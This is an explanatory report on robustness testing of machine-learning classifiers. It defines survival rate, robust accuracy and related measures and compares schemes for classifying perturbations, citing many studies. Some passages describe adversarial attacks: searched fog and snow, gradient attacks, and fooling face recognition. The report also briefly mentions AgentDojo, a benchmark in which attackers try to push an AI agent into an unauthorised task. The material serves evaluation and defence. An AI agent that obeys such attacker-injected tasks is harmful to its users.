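# Survival rates under input perturbation: noise, corruption, missing data, distribution shift and adversarial inputs in robustness testing

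## What does a robustness test do?

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps performing well when its inputs change. A robustness test measures this by altering inputs on purpose, running the system on them and counting how often the answer is still right. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines a trained model as robust if it performs reliably under specified changes in its input data. Testers can work with this definition, but someone has to specify the changes, and the result holds only for those changes. A draft international standard, quoted in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), defines robustness more broadly as the degree to which a system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which no test could check.

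### Clean accuracy

A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. During training, developers give it inputs with the correct answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. Developers keep some examples out of training. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe the usual practice of splitting labelled data into training, validation and test sets, then judging the model by its accuracy on the test set, the percentage of correct predictions.

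Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used this scheme to compare machines with people. The classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs in its test set right, so its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that it answers correctly, is 90%. Blind guessing among 16 equally common categories would get 6.25%, or about 62 photographs, so even a classifier that extracts nothing from ruined images will usually score a little above zero.

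Clean accuracy is the baseline for a robustness test. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) plot accuracy against perturbation strength, with clean accuracy as the point at zero perturbation. Without that point, a reader can't tell how much a perturbation lowered accuracy. For example, a classifier that scores 60% in fog may have scored only 61% in clear weather, which would mean that fog has little effect on it.

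### One test, step by step

A perturbation is any change to an input, or to the population of inputs, that a tester makes or finds in order to test the system. Severity is its strength. With blur as the perturbation, the test on the 1,000 photographs goes like this:

1. Take the first photograph, which carries the label "dog".
2. Blur a copy of it at the chosen severity.
3. Run the classifier on the blurred copy and record its answer.
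4. Compare that answer with the label. "Dog" is a success and "bear" is a failure.
5. Do the same for the other 999 photographs and count the successes.

If the classifier labels 720 of the 1,000 blurred photographs correctly, its robust accuracy at this severity is 72%. A survival rate counts only the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly when they were clean. The same procedure works for all five usual kinds of change: noise, corruption, missing data, distribution shift and adversarial inputs. Testers make the change in step 2, but for distribution shift they take photographs from a different source instead of editing each one.

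Step 4 has a variant for cases where nobody knows the correct answer, which is common once a system is in use. The tester checks only whether the system gives the same answer for the altered image as for the original. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) treats agreement and accuracy as separate requirements and uses a tiny example to show how their results can differ. A standard image network, ResNet50, classified three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. It was right on a third of the originals and a third of the copies, so changing the brightness did not reduce its accuracy. Yet one of the six copies got a different answer from its original. The agreement check detected this instability, which accuracy missed, but it also passes a system that repeats the same mistake on both images.

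Severity needs to be chosen carefully. Most tests use a few fixed settings. Geirhos and colleagues applied seven of their twelve image manipulations at eight strengths each, with contrast, for example, ranging from 100% down to 1%. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used five levels of blur and five of noise, and set the top noise level at 200 because people in a pilot still did well at 100. But the same setting can affect pictures differently. Hu and colleagues point out that extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. They instead measure severity for each picture, using a formula that estimates how much visual information the change has destroyed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

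Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used that scale to check ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies each corruption at five preset settings. Its images with Gaussian blur covered only 56% of the scale. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark had almost no images in the milder half. When Shen and colleagues tested across the whole range, two variants of the same network swapped places in the ranking, so the choice of settings had determined which one looked more robust.

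This is a good reason to ask for accuracy at several severities and to distrust a verdict of "robust" or "not robust". McCoppin and colleagues regard robustness as a continuum with a practical minimum. In their example, a program reads handwriting to sort mail. If its error rate rises above 5%, correcting the mistakes costs more than the program saves, so how gradually accuracy declines beyond that point no longer matters.

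### Does the correct answer stay correct?

This counting assumes that the label of the clean photograph is also correct for the altered one. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) defines a set of perturbations as label-preserving if the true answer to the original question remains correct after every change in the set. Examples include a mild shift in brightness and a crop that keeps the relevant object in view. Testers need the assumption because relabelling every altered image by hand is slow and expensive. Riccio and Tonella call this the oracle problem (in software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the expected answer). Testers usually get round it by starting from inputs with known labels and keeping the changes small.

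If the tester increases the blur until the dog is a brown smear, the label is still "dog", but a person could not tell the dog from an armchair. The classifier cannot decline to answer, so it returns one of its 16 categories, much as the animal classifier in Riccio and Tonella's example names an animal when given a picture of a car. The tester records a failure but learns little about the classifier from it, because there was hardly anything left to recognise.

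Experiments with people show roughly where that point lies. Shen and colleagues showed images to 7,718 participants for a fifth of a second each and found that human accuracy falls slowly as the visual change grows, then drops quickly past a turning point. Hu and colleagues, with about 2,000 participants, used this to set a limit for testing. The machine must keep performing well up to the largest change that leaves human performance intact. On their scale from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for colour changes. These limits are for one easy task, deciding whether a picture shows a car. Telling a border collie from an Eskimo dog, as Dodge and Karam asked people to do, presumably becomes impossible at much smaller changes.

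Some usable information can remain in an image past the human limit. Under heavy noise, beyond about 0.85 on the same scale, the three best networks in Shen and colleagues' comparison were more accurate than people. So a tester who discards every image that people get wrong will discard some that a network could have got right. That loss seems acceptable for a test whose failures are meaningful, provided the tester reports the cut-off.

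Heavy blur can remove the evidence needed to recognize a dog in a photo, even though the correct label is still "dog". Other changes alter the correct label itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. A model that still answers "3" is now wrong, but a test that keeps the old label counts it as right. Keeping the original label can therefore make a system look worse than it is under heavy blur and better than it is when the perturbation changes the correct answer.

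Limiting the size of a change does not ensure that the input's correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph. The two changes were equally large in pixel distance, but only the first changed the correct label. They also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, so testers cannot rely on a simple formula to identify which changes preserve the label.

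How often the original label stops being correct depends on the method. Riccio and Tonella had 220 people assess images from five programs that generate test inputs automatically. All five could produce images that people recognised as belonging to the subject, but the original label did not always apply to them. The same problem occurs with text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of language systems, cites a study in which the correct answer changed, or human raters disagreed about it, for a significant portion of altered sentences.

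*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) offers only two complete remedies: use changes that cannot alter the answer, or have people label the results. The first is very limiting. The second takes a lot of labour. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 people so that two could judge each image, with the option of saying that it showed nothing valid. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* uses an opposite, less laborious check, a control that deliberately removes the part of the image containing the evidence. Support for the correct answer should then fall. If it does not, the system was getting the answer from somewhere else.

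### Testing and proving

A robustness test checks a model's output on particular inputs. Formal verification, the other main way to assess robustness, uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Wang and colleagues give the example that if a network correctly classifies a photograph as a car, it should still do so when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A tester might try the original and every whole-degree rotation in each direction, eleven angles in all. Even if all eleven pass, an angle of 2.7 degrees could still fail, whereas a proof would cover every angle in the range.

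McCoppin and colleagues note that exact guarantees of robustness can take an impractical amount of computation, and many verification methods use a conservative approximation, which proves a smaller region than the one in which the network is actually robust. Testing approaches the boundary of the robust region from outside, because each failure a tester finds shows that the region ends before that point. There is usually a gap between the largest proven region and the nearest known failure, and nobody knows whether the network is robust there.

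A proof of this kind also covers only inputs close to the ones it starts from, and it still assumes that changes within the allowed limit leave the correct label the same. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that, for 87% of its test images, was guaranteed to keep its answer as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The guarantee was sound, but it didn't establish that the answer should stay the same. Within the same limit, they could alter images by hand so that human labellers saw a different digit, and the classifier agreed with the labellers on only 12% of these images.

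### Changes to inputs, not to training data

Robustness tests change the inputs to a trained model and leave the model itself alone. An attacker can also interfere earlier, for instance by slipping mislabelled pictures into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Security researchers call this poisoning, and Owotogbe and colleagues list it separately from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between the quality of the data during training and the changes that occur when a system is in use. Poisoning requires different tests, and this report doesn't cover it. Developers often train on blurred or noisy pictures to make a model more robust, and they then test that model in the same way as any other.

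### Average case and worst case

There are countless ways to disturb a photograph slightly, and the tester also has to decide which of them count. This choice changes the meaning of the result more than any other.

The tester can draw perturbations at random. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes random perturbations as independent of both the input and the model, so they are not chosen to cause errors. Accuracy over many such draws is average-case performance, or how well the system handles typical perturbations. Shen and colleagues classify image corruption tests as tests of average-case performance.

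A tester can also measure worst-case performance by searching for the single most damaging disturbance within the permitted limits and scoring the system on it. The search normally uses the model as a guide, which is why *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) applies the term "worst-case" to attacks optimised to confuse one given network. In practice, the score reflects only the most damaging disturbance the search found, and a better search may find a more damaging one.

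Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 100 slightly different versions of each of the 1,000 photographs, and the classifier gets exactly one version of each photograph wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because every photograph has a version that it misclassifies.

Average-case and worst-case figures can both be correct. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and proposes a compromise that requires a system to withstand most perturbations instead of all. That may be enough for a camera in bad weather, but it is less reassuring for a spam filter, because spammers will look for the perturbations it fails to withstand.

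## How are perturbed inputs sorted into five kinds?

The usual list of five kinds of perturbation is based partly on the form of a change and partly on how someone selects it. For example, two testers may both add fog to photographs, but one adds it at random and the other searches for the fog that harms the model's performance most. Researchers have not agreed on the list, and their own schemes classify perturbations differently.

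Noise is random variation in input values that does not depend on the system under test, such as a small random change in the brightness of every pixel.

Corruption is a structured degradation of an input. For example, fog whitens whole regions of a photograph, and blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. To corrupt text, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a study of how to choose test inputs, uses wrong autocompletions, faulty auto-corrections, translations of single words and one-letter typos.

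Missing data means that parts of the input are absent, masked or replaced by a filled-in value, for example when a loan application lacks the applicant's income.

Distribution shift is a difference between the population of inputs used to train a system and the population it is tested or used on. The populations can differ in which inputs occur, how often they occur, or both.

An adversarial input is one that someone chose, by search or by hand, because it makes this system fail.

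| Kind | What selects the change? | Does it act on one input or a population? | Does it distort or remove information? | Can the tester set its severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance | One input | Distorts | Yes, for example by standard deviation |
| Corruption | The environment, or a program that imitates it | One input | Distorts, and removes at high severity | Yes, usually in preset steps |
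| Missing data | Chance or the environment | One input | Removes, and a filled-in value may also mislead | Yes, by the share of fields removed |
| Distribution shift | The environment | A population | Neither, if each input is intact | Only if the tester controls the mix of inputs |
| Adversarial input | A search for failure | Usually one input | Either | Usually, by a limit on the size of the change |

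Some of these entries are rough. Missing data, for example, can have several causes. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, delete values from tables in three ways. The chance of deletion can be the same for every value, depend on other columns, or depend on the value itself. If high earners tend to leave the income box empty, whether an income is missing depends partly on its size.

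Whether a perturbation distorts or removes information also depends on its severity. In one of Islam and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a dog gradually loses contrast until the fur, snout and ears fade and only a silhouette remains, which looks like a black cat. Although the tester deleted no part of the image, the contrast change removed the details that identified the dog.

A distribution shift can lower accuracy without changing any input. Suppose a test set has 800 photographs taken by day and 200 taken at night, and a classifier gets 760 of the daytime photographs right (95%) and 140 of the night-time ones (70%). Its clean accuracy is 90%. At a new site, 80% of the photographs are taken at night. If the classifier does as well as before on each type, its accuracy there will be 75%, because more of the photographs are the harder night-time ones.

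A single severity setting can control more than one change. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), noise severity is a number from 0 to 1, and raising it increases both the standard deviation of the noise and the number of sensor channels that receive it. A test that varied only the standard deviation would measure something different. Many distribution shifts have no severity setting. For example, a second hospital differs from the first in its patients, scanners and staff, and a tester can't increase those differences in steps.

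### Other ways to divide them

The most common scheme divides robustness into two categories. Owotogbe and colleagues separate adversarial robustness, which concerns changes designed to mislead a model, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes without malicious intent, such as sensor noise, compression, weather and drift over time. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, an analysis of the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, find the same division in the literature under the names "adversarial" and "natural". They give "distribution shift" as another name for the natural category, while Owotogbe and colleagues place distribution shift in both categories because an attacker can cause a shift too.

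Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, sort perturbed inputs into three groups: distributional shifts, noisy and spatially distorted inputs, and adversarial attacks. They put weather, lighting and loss of image quality in the first group and blur, pixelation and noise in the second. A tester would probably struggle to tell loss of image quality from blur.

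Shifts can also be divided by whether anyone edited the images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified photographs and synthetic if someone altered existing photographs to test robustness. Gaussian noise, simulated fog and adversarial examples are all synthetic shifts under this definition.

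*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) divides perturbations into data corruptions, which change the inputs themselves, and sub-population shifts, which change only how often each input occurs. Its examples of corruptions include street noise in speech recognition, rounding errors in finance and adversarial examples in vision. The night-time photographs are an example of a sub-population shift.

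| Scheme | Gaussian noise | Fog added by a program | A new mix of unedited inputs | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Non-adversarial | Non-adversarial | Non-adversarial, unless an attacker causes it | Adversarial |
| Gupta and Passerone | Noisy or distorted | Distributional shift | Distributional shift | Adversarial |
| Taori and colleagues | Synthetic | Synthetic | Natural | Synthetic |
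| Blanchet and colleagues | Data corruption | Data corruption | Sub-population shift | Data corruption |

The schemes sort by different properties and suit different purposes. Owotogbe and colleagues' division is useful to someone worried about attackers. Blanchet and colleagues use theirs to calculate stability, which they define as the smallest change to the data that raises a model's error to a chosen level. They set one penalty for altering an input and another for altering its weight. An infinite penalty on altering inputs leaves only sub-population shifts, and an infinite penalty on altering weights leaves only corruptions. When both penalties are finite, the calculation can find a damaging combination that a test of either alone would miss.

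Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combine most of the five kinds in one experiment. They work mainly with tables, including measurements of wine and of dried beans, and perturb them in four ways:

- They add Gaussian noise to each column in proportion to the column's spread.
- They mask entries at random and fill each gap with the median.
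- They permute some columns, which means shuffling the values among the records, so that one wine receives another wine's acidity.
- They run three gradient-based attacks, which use the model's own mathematics to work out which small changes will mislead it.

Permutation is hard to place among the five kinds because it needs a population to draw values from but damages individual records. Shuffling a table's acidity column, for example, leaves the column as a whole looking normal, but the values in each record no longer belong together. Islam and colleagues count swapped values as corruptions, which seems the better category because a classifier has to classify each damaged record. Mikriukov and colleagues score whether explanations of the model's answers stay stable, not whether the answers stay correct, so their results are not survival rates, though a tester could use the same perturbations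 to measure survival.

### Where the kinds overlap

Gaussian noise is both noise and a corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists it first among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. Islam and colleagues treat missing values as a type of corruption too. They list spatter, random blotches that hide parts of the picture, as an image noise, though it could equally count as missing data.

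Distribution shift overlaps with the other four kinds. If a tester adds fog to every photograph in a test set, the distribution shifts too, because the classifier learned from mostly clear photographs. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* describes sensor faults as a shift on the input side. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* treats corrupted data as natural distribution shift and adversarial data as malicious distribution shift. This usage is consistent, but it makes "distribution shift" mean little more than a difference in the inputs.

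The term "distribution shift" is more useful if kept for differences between populations whose individual inputs nobody has edited. Taori and colleagues ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to edited images often carried over little, or not at all, to new collections of unedited photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a more mixed picture. It cites evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, but also experiments in which robustness to the usual artificial corruptions did not predict robustness to natural ones. Testers therefore have to check whether robustness carries over, and reporting success with artificial fog as success under "distribution shift" invites readers to assume that it does.

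### "Adversarial" as a rule for selecting changes

Adversarial inputs overlap with the other kinds in a different way. Noise, corruption, missing data and distribution shift describe what happens to inputs, while "adversarial" describes why a particular input was chosen for the test, so almost any form of change can be adversarial.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definitions show the difference in mathematical form. Here f is the classifier, x an input, y its correct label and P the probability of a correct answer:

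- corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c in a set C, of P[f(c(x)) = y]
- adversarial robustness = the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P[f(x + δ) = y]

The first formula takes an average over a set of changes C, which includes blur and fog, while the second takes a minimum over small adjustments to the pixels, δ. (Read literally, the second formula defines a single change that does the most damage across all inputs, but most attacks look for a new change for each input.) Most research has varied both the type of change and the use of an average or minimum at once, which makes it easy to mistake adversarial inputs for a separate form of perturbation, made up of faint, meaningless patterns spread across the image.

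In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) generated fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which is common in graphics programs and which Hendrycks and Dietterich also used for ImageNet-C. Instead of generating the fog at random, they searched for the settings that would push the classifier towards a particular wrong answer. They did the same with the brightness and direction of snowflakes and with a patterned noise called Gabor noise. In their sample images, random versions hardly affected the classifiers, while the optimised versions produced confident errors. The optimised snow did more damage than a heavy random snowfall, even though it was lighter. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies the same idea to fog in aerial and satellite images.

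The search can be as simple as trying several random fogs and keeping the worst. Suppose a program generates fogs at a fixed severity, and each fog has a 5% chance of making a classifier misread any given photograph, independently of the other fogs. With one fog per photograph, 95% of the photographs survive. If the tester generates ten fogs for each photograph and counts only the worst, about 60% survive, and with 100 fogs fewer than 1% do.

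An attacker can also choose which fields are missing. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) describes earlier work by Globerson and Roweis in which an attacker can set a limited number of an input's values to zero and picks the ones that hurt the classifier's performance most.

For populations, testers search for the mix of inputs on which a model does worst. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, argue for measuring worst-case performance over a range of possible shifts. In one example, doctors change how they order tests while a diagnosis model's patients stay the same. Blanchet and colleagues calculate what they call the most sensitive distribution, which alters inputs and their weights together.

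An adversarial test can use unedited inputs, as ImageNet-A does. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified, selected from a large number of labelled images downloaded from Flickr and other sites. Taori and colleagues classify it as a natural shift, because nobody altered the pictures, and also call it "adversarially filtered". Both descriptions are correct, since the second refers to how the pictures were selected.

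Noise is slightly different because by definition it takes no account of the system, so a pattern found by search is no longer noise, even if it looks the same to a person. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an intermediate case called "semi-random" noise, in which an attacker looks for the worst change within a randomly chosen set of directions. A direction here is a pattern of increases and decreases across the pixels. The change is close to random when only one direction is available, and it is the worst case when all of them are. Selection against the system is therefore a matter of degree, which suggests that adversarial inputs are not a separate form of change.

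The rule doesn't depend on malice either, although definitions of adversarial robustness often mention intent. A company that attacks its own model to find weaknesses produces adversarial inputs. If someone throws mud at a camera to cause harm, but without regard to how the system works, the result is an ordinary corruption.

### Why keep a separate category?

A separate category for adversarial inputs is useful in practice because a search for such inputs needs a different kind of test and its result has a different meaning. Since a search can use any form of change, though, it would be more logical to drop the category and mark each of the other four as random or searched.

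To run a random test, a tester needs to choose how to change the inputs and how severely. An adversarial test also needs a description of the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) treats the test as a game, in which the tester must specify what the attacker and the defender can each do and what each stands to lose. The attacker's goal can change what counts as a failure. If someone tries to enter a secure building by fooling face recognition, they succeed only if the system mistakes them for a person with access, not for another stranger. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to describe at least one convincing situation in which those rules would apply. Tests with random noise don't need such a situation, because sensors are noisy even when there is no attacker.

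The search also has to suit the model. Mikriukov and colleagues applied noise, missing values and permutation to all five types of model they trained on tabular data, but ran their gradient-based attacks on only one, a small neural network. Three of the others are built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, so these attacks have no gradient to follow. The fifth, logistic regression, has a usable gradient, so they could have attacked it too. A blank entry for a tree-based model in that experiment would not mean the model was safe, because nobody had tried a suitable attack on it.

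Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the system. Tamponi and colleagues write that protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist would still want to know about missing reports and changes in the population.

Survival rates also mean different things for random perturbations and for searches. If 80% of photographs survive fog drawn at random, that figure estimates how the classifier will do in similar fog, and testing more photographs makes the estimate more precise. If 80% survive a search, that figure is only an upper limit on worst-case survival, which can be much lower. In a ten-category test by Gupta and Passerone, a ConvNeXt-L classifier got every clean image right. A quick single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 89.4%, and an attack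 that took many small steps, with the same limit on the total change, reduced it to 8.4%.

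## How is a survival rate calculated and read?

"Survival rate" has no standard definition in robustness testing, and researchers use "survival" for several quantities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) defines survival time as how long a system keeps working correctly before it fails. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) studies watermarks and other protective signals hidden in images, and its "Protection Survival Ratio" is a signal's score after some number of edits divided by its score before any editing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges in measuring AI reliability. Readers therefore need to know what the testers counted to interpret a survival rate.

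Here, the survival rate S is the probability that a system answers a perturbed input correctly, given that it answered the clean version correctly:

S = P(correct on the perturbed input | correct on the clean input)

To estimate S, a tester runs the system on the clean and perturbed versions of every input, then calculates what share of the inputs it got right when clean it still gets right when perturbed. The result applies to one kind of perturbation at one severity. Distribution shift needs a different calculation, because a photograph from a new source has no clean version to compare it with.

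### One count, several measures

Suppose a tester applies a mild blur to the 1,000 photographs from the earlier example, of which the classifier got 900 right when they were clean. The results fall into five groups:

| Answer to the clean photograph | Answer to the blurred photograph | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 810 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 60 |
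| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 20 |

These counts give four different measures of robustness:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 810 ÷ 900 | 90.0% |
| Robust accuracy | (810 + 20) ÷ 1,000 | 83.0% |
| Ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy | 830 ÷ 900 | 92.2% |
| Prediction stability | (810 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 87.0% |

(The survival rate equals the clean accuracy here only by coincidence.)

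Robust accuracy is the figure that matters to someone who has to use the classifier on blurred photographs, but it is less useful for judging the effect of the blur. Of the 170 blurred photographs the classifier got wrong, it had already got 80 wrong when they were clean, so the survival rate leaves those 80 out.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of accuracies to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and booking systems. It caps the ratio at 1 in case a perturbation raises accuracy. The ratio is never lower than the survival rate, because it also counts wrong answers that became right. In the example, those 20 photographs add 2.2 percentage points.

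Many publications report only clean and robust accuracy, which aren't enough to calculate the survival rate exactly. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right when they are clean and 830 right when they are blurred. Up to 100 of those 830 could be photographs it got wrong when clean, so between 730 and 830 of the original 900 stayed right. The survival rate is therefore between 81.1% and 92.2%.

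The ratio has an advantage for systems whose answers vary from run to run, as most agents' answers do. Suppose an agent completes each task 90% of the time, however the instructions are worded. If the tester runs each task once with the original wording and once with a new wording, the survival rate will be about 90%, which looks like a loss of 10%. The ratio will be about 100%, correctly showing that the rewording had no effect. A tester who prefers the survival rate can run the clean inputs a second time and count how many right answers survive, to see how much of the loss occurs without any perturbation.

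The two measures are equal in a worst-case test that counts every clean mistake as a failure. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, count this way because an attacker allowed to make a small change may also make none. No wrong answer can then become right, so robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the survival rate. With the figures above, robust accuracy would be 81.0%, and the ratio and the survival rate would both be 90.0%.

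All these measures need to be compared with chance. Tang and Bharati report that cropping an image cut the share of correctly recovered bits in one watermark, VINE, from 100% to 50.4%. Guessing every bit would also get about half of them right, so practically none of the message survived. Similarly, 50% survival may be no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions but is well above chance with 16 categories.

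### Which answer should the system give?

Robust accuracy and prediction stability compare the new answer with different things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, used this comparison to sort the definitions of robustness in earlier research into three types. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates the same three and defines a measure for each:

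- For corrupted-instance robustness, the new answer must match the correct label of the original input. This is robust accuracy, 83.0% in the example.
- For prediction-change robustness, the new answer must match the system's own answer to the original input. This is prediction stability, 87.0% in the example.
- For error-region robustness, the new answer must match the correct label of the perturbed input, which may have changed.

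If the blur leaves every label as it was, error-region robustness is also 83.0%. But suppose an edit changes what is shown in 30 of the 830 photographs that the tester marked right, as when the handwritten "3" became a "5", and the classifier still gives the old labels. Error-region robustness is then only 80.0%. Liu finds the corrupted-instance measure more convenient because it avoids the relabelling problem. Liu also warns that researchers often confuse the definitions and then publish claims that only seem to contradict each other.

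Diochnos and colleagues show that the three definitions agree if the system was right about the clean input and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. This is a good argument for the survival rate, which includes only inputs that the system got right when clean. If the perturbations also leave the correct labels unchanged, all three comparisons give the same 810 successes.

A tester can't get robust accuracy from clean accuracy and prediction stability alone. Liu derives a formula for doing so when neither the data nor the model favours any category. If A is clean accuracy and A* is prediction stability, then:

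robust accuracy = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*)

The formula gives 79.6% for the blurred photographs, but the actual figure is 83.0%. It can be rearranged as A × A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*), which would be accurate if wrong answers were as stable as right ones and every wrong answer that changed became right. In the example, 90% of the right answers stayed the same but only 60% of the wrong ones did, and only half of the wrong answers that changed became right.

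### Other names in use

The term "adversarial accuracy" can refer to different measures. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library, uses it for the survival rate, the share of inputs classified correctly when clean that stay correct under attack. McCoppin and colleagues use it for robust accuracy, the share of all attacked inputs that a classifier gets right. If the blur in the example were an attack, the adversarial accuracy would be 90.0% by the library's definition and 83.0% by McCoppin and colleagues'.

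Attack success rates vary in the same way. If the tester counts only the 900 photographs that the model got right when they were clean, the attack succeeds on 90 of them, or 10%, which is one minus the survival rate. If the tester counts every wrong answer among all 1,000 photographs, the success rate is 17%, although the attack caused only 90 of those 170 errors.

When an attacker wants one particular result, the attack success rate is not one minus the survival rate. An agent that gets confused and does nothing has failed its user, but the attacker hasn't succeeded either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of benchmarks, lists three separate measures for AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to get an agent to carry out an unauthorised task: how well the agent works without an attack, how well it works during one, and how often it does what the attacker wanted.

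A pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the number of tests run. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models and counts a pass when two answers are related in the expected way. If a tester changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so exhausted", a sentiment model should give the same answer, so the pass rate for such changes measures prediction stability. If the tester adds a negation to a question, the answer should reverse, and a model that repeats its first answer fails. A pass rate that combines both kinds of test is therefore neither a survival rate nor a measure of stability.

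### A weak model can have a high survival rate

A survival rate counts only the inputs that a system got right before perturbation, so a poor system can score very well. A program that answers "dog" to every photograph will get about 62 of the 1,000 right, the same as blind guessing. Blurring the photographs never changes its answer, so the program's survival rate is 100%, while its robust accuracy is about 6%.

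The same thing can happen with more sensible systems. Suppose a second classifier gets only 600 of the clean photographs right and keeps 570 of them right after the blur. Its survival rate is 95%, against 90% for the original classifier. But the original may have a lower rate only because it also recognises harder photographs. Suppose it got the same 600 right and kept 585 of them (97.5%), and also got 300 harder ones right and kept 225 of those (75%). Its survival rate is then higher than the second classifier's on the photographs that both recognised.

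Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, conclude that robustness is not informative if a model's baseline performance is inadequate. Before adding noise, they checked that their classifiers' clean accuracy was close to published results for the same data. Rabanser and colleagues see separating robustness from ability as an advantage, since a less capable system can be highly reliable at the tasks it can do. That is fair if the goal is to measure how a perturbation affects a system. Someone choosing between systems also needs their clean accuracy, and preferably survival rates for the inputs that both systems got right.

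### Survival as a curve

A tester who repeats the test at several severities can plot survival as a curve. The curve starts at 100%, because the count includes only inputs the model handles correctly at zero severity, and it usually falls as severity increases. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves for attacks, in place of measurements at a single severity. Risse and colleagues then used them to compare published models. Their curves show the share of all inputs that fail, so they start at the clean error rate.

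One of their comparisons used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by up to a fixed number of steps on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of one step, robust accuracy was 62% for a model trained on attacked images and 57% for a model trained with a method called robust loss. With a limit of four steps, the figures were 32% and 43%, and at eight they were 8% and 27%. The first model was the most robust of all five tested when the limit was one step, but at eight steps it was the least robust of the four that had been specially trained.

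When curves cross like this, results at a single severity can't show which model is more robust. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of severities, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier does better throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they reviewed from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one severity.

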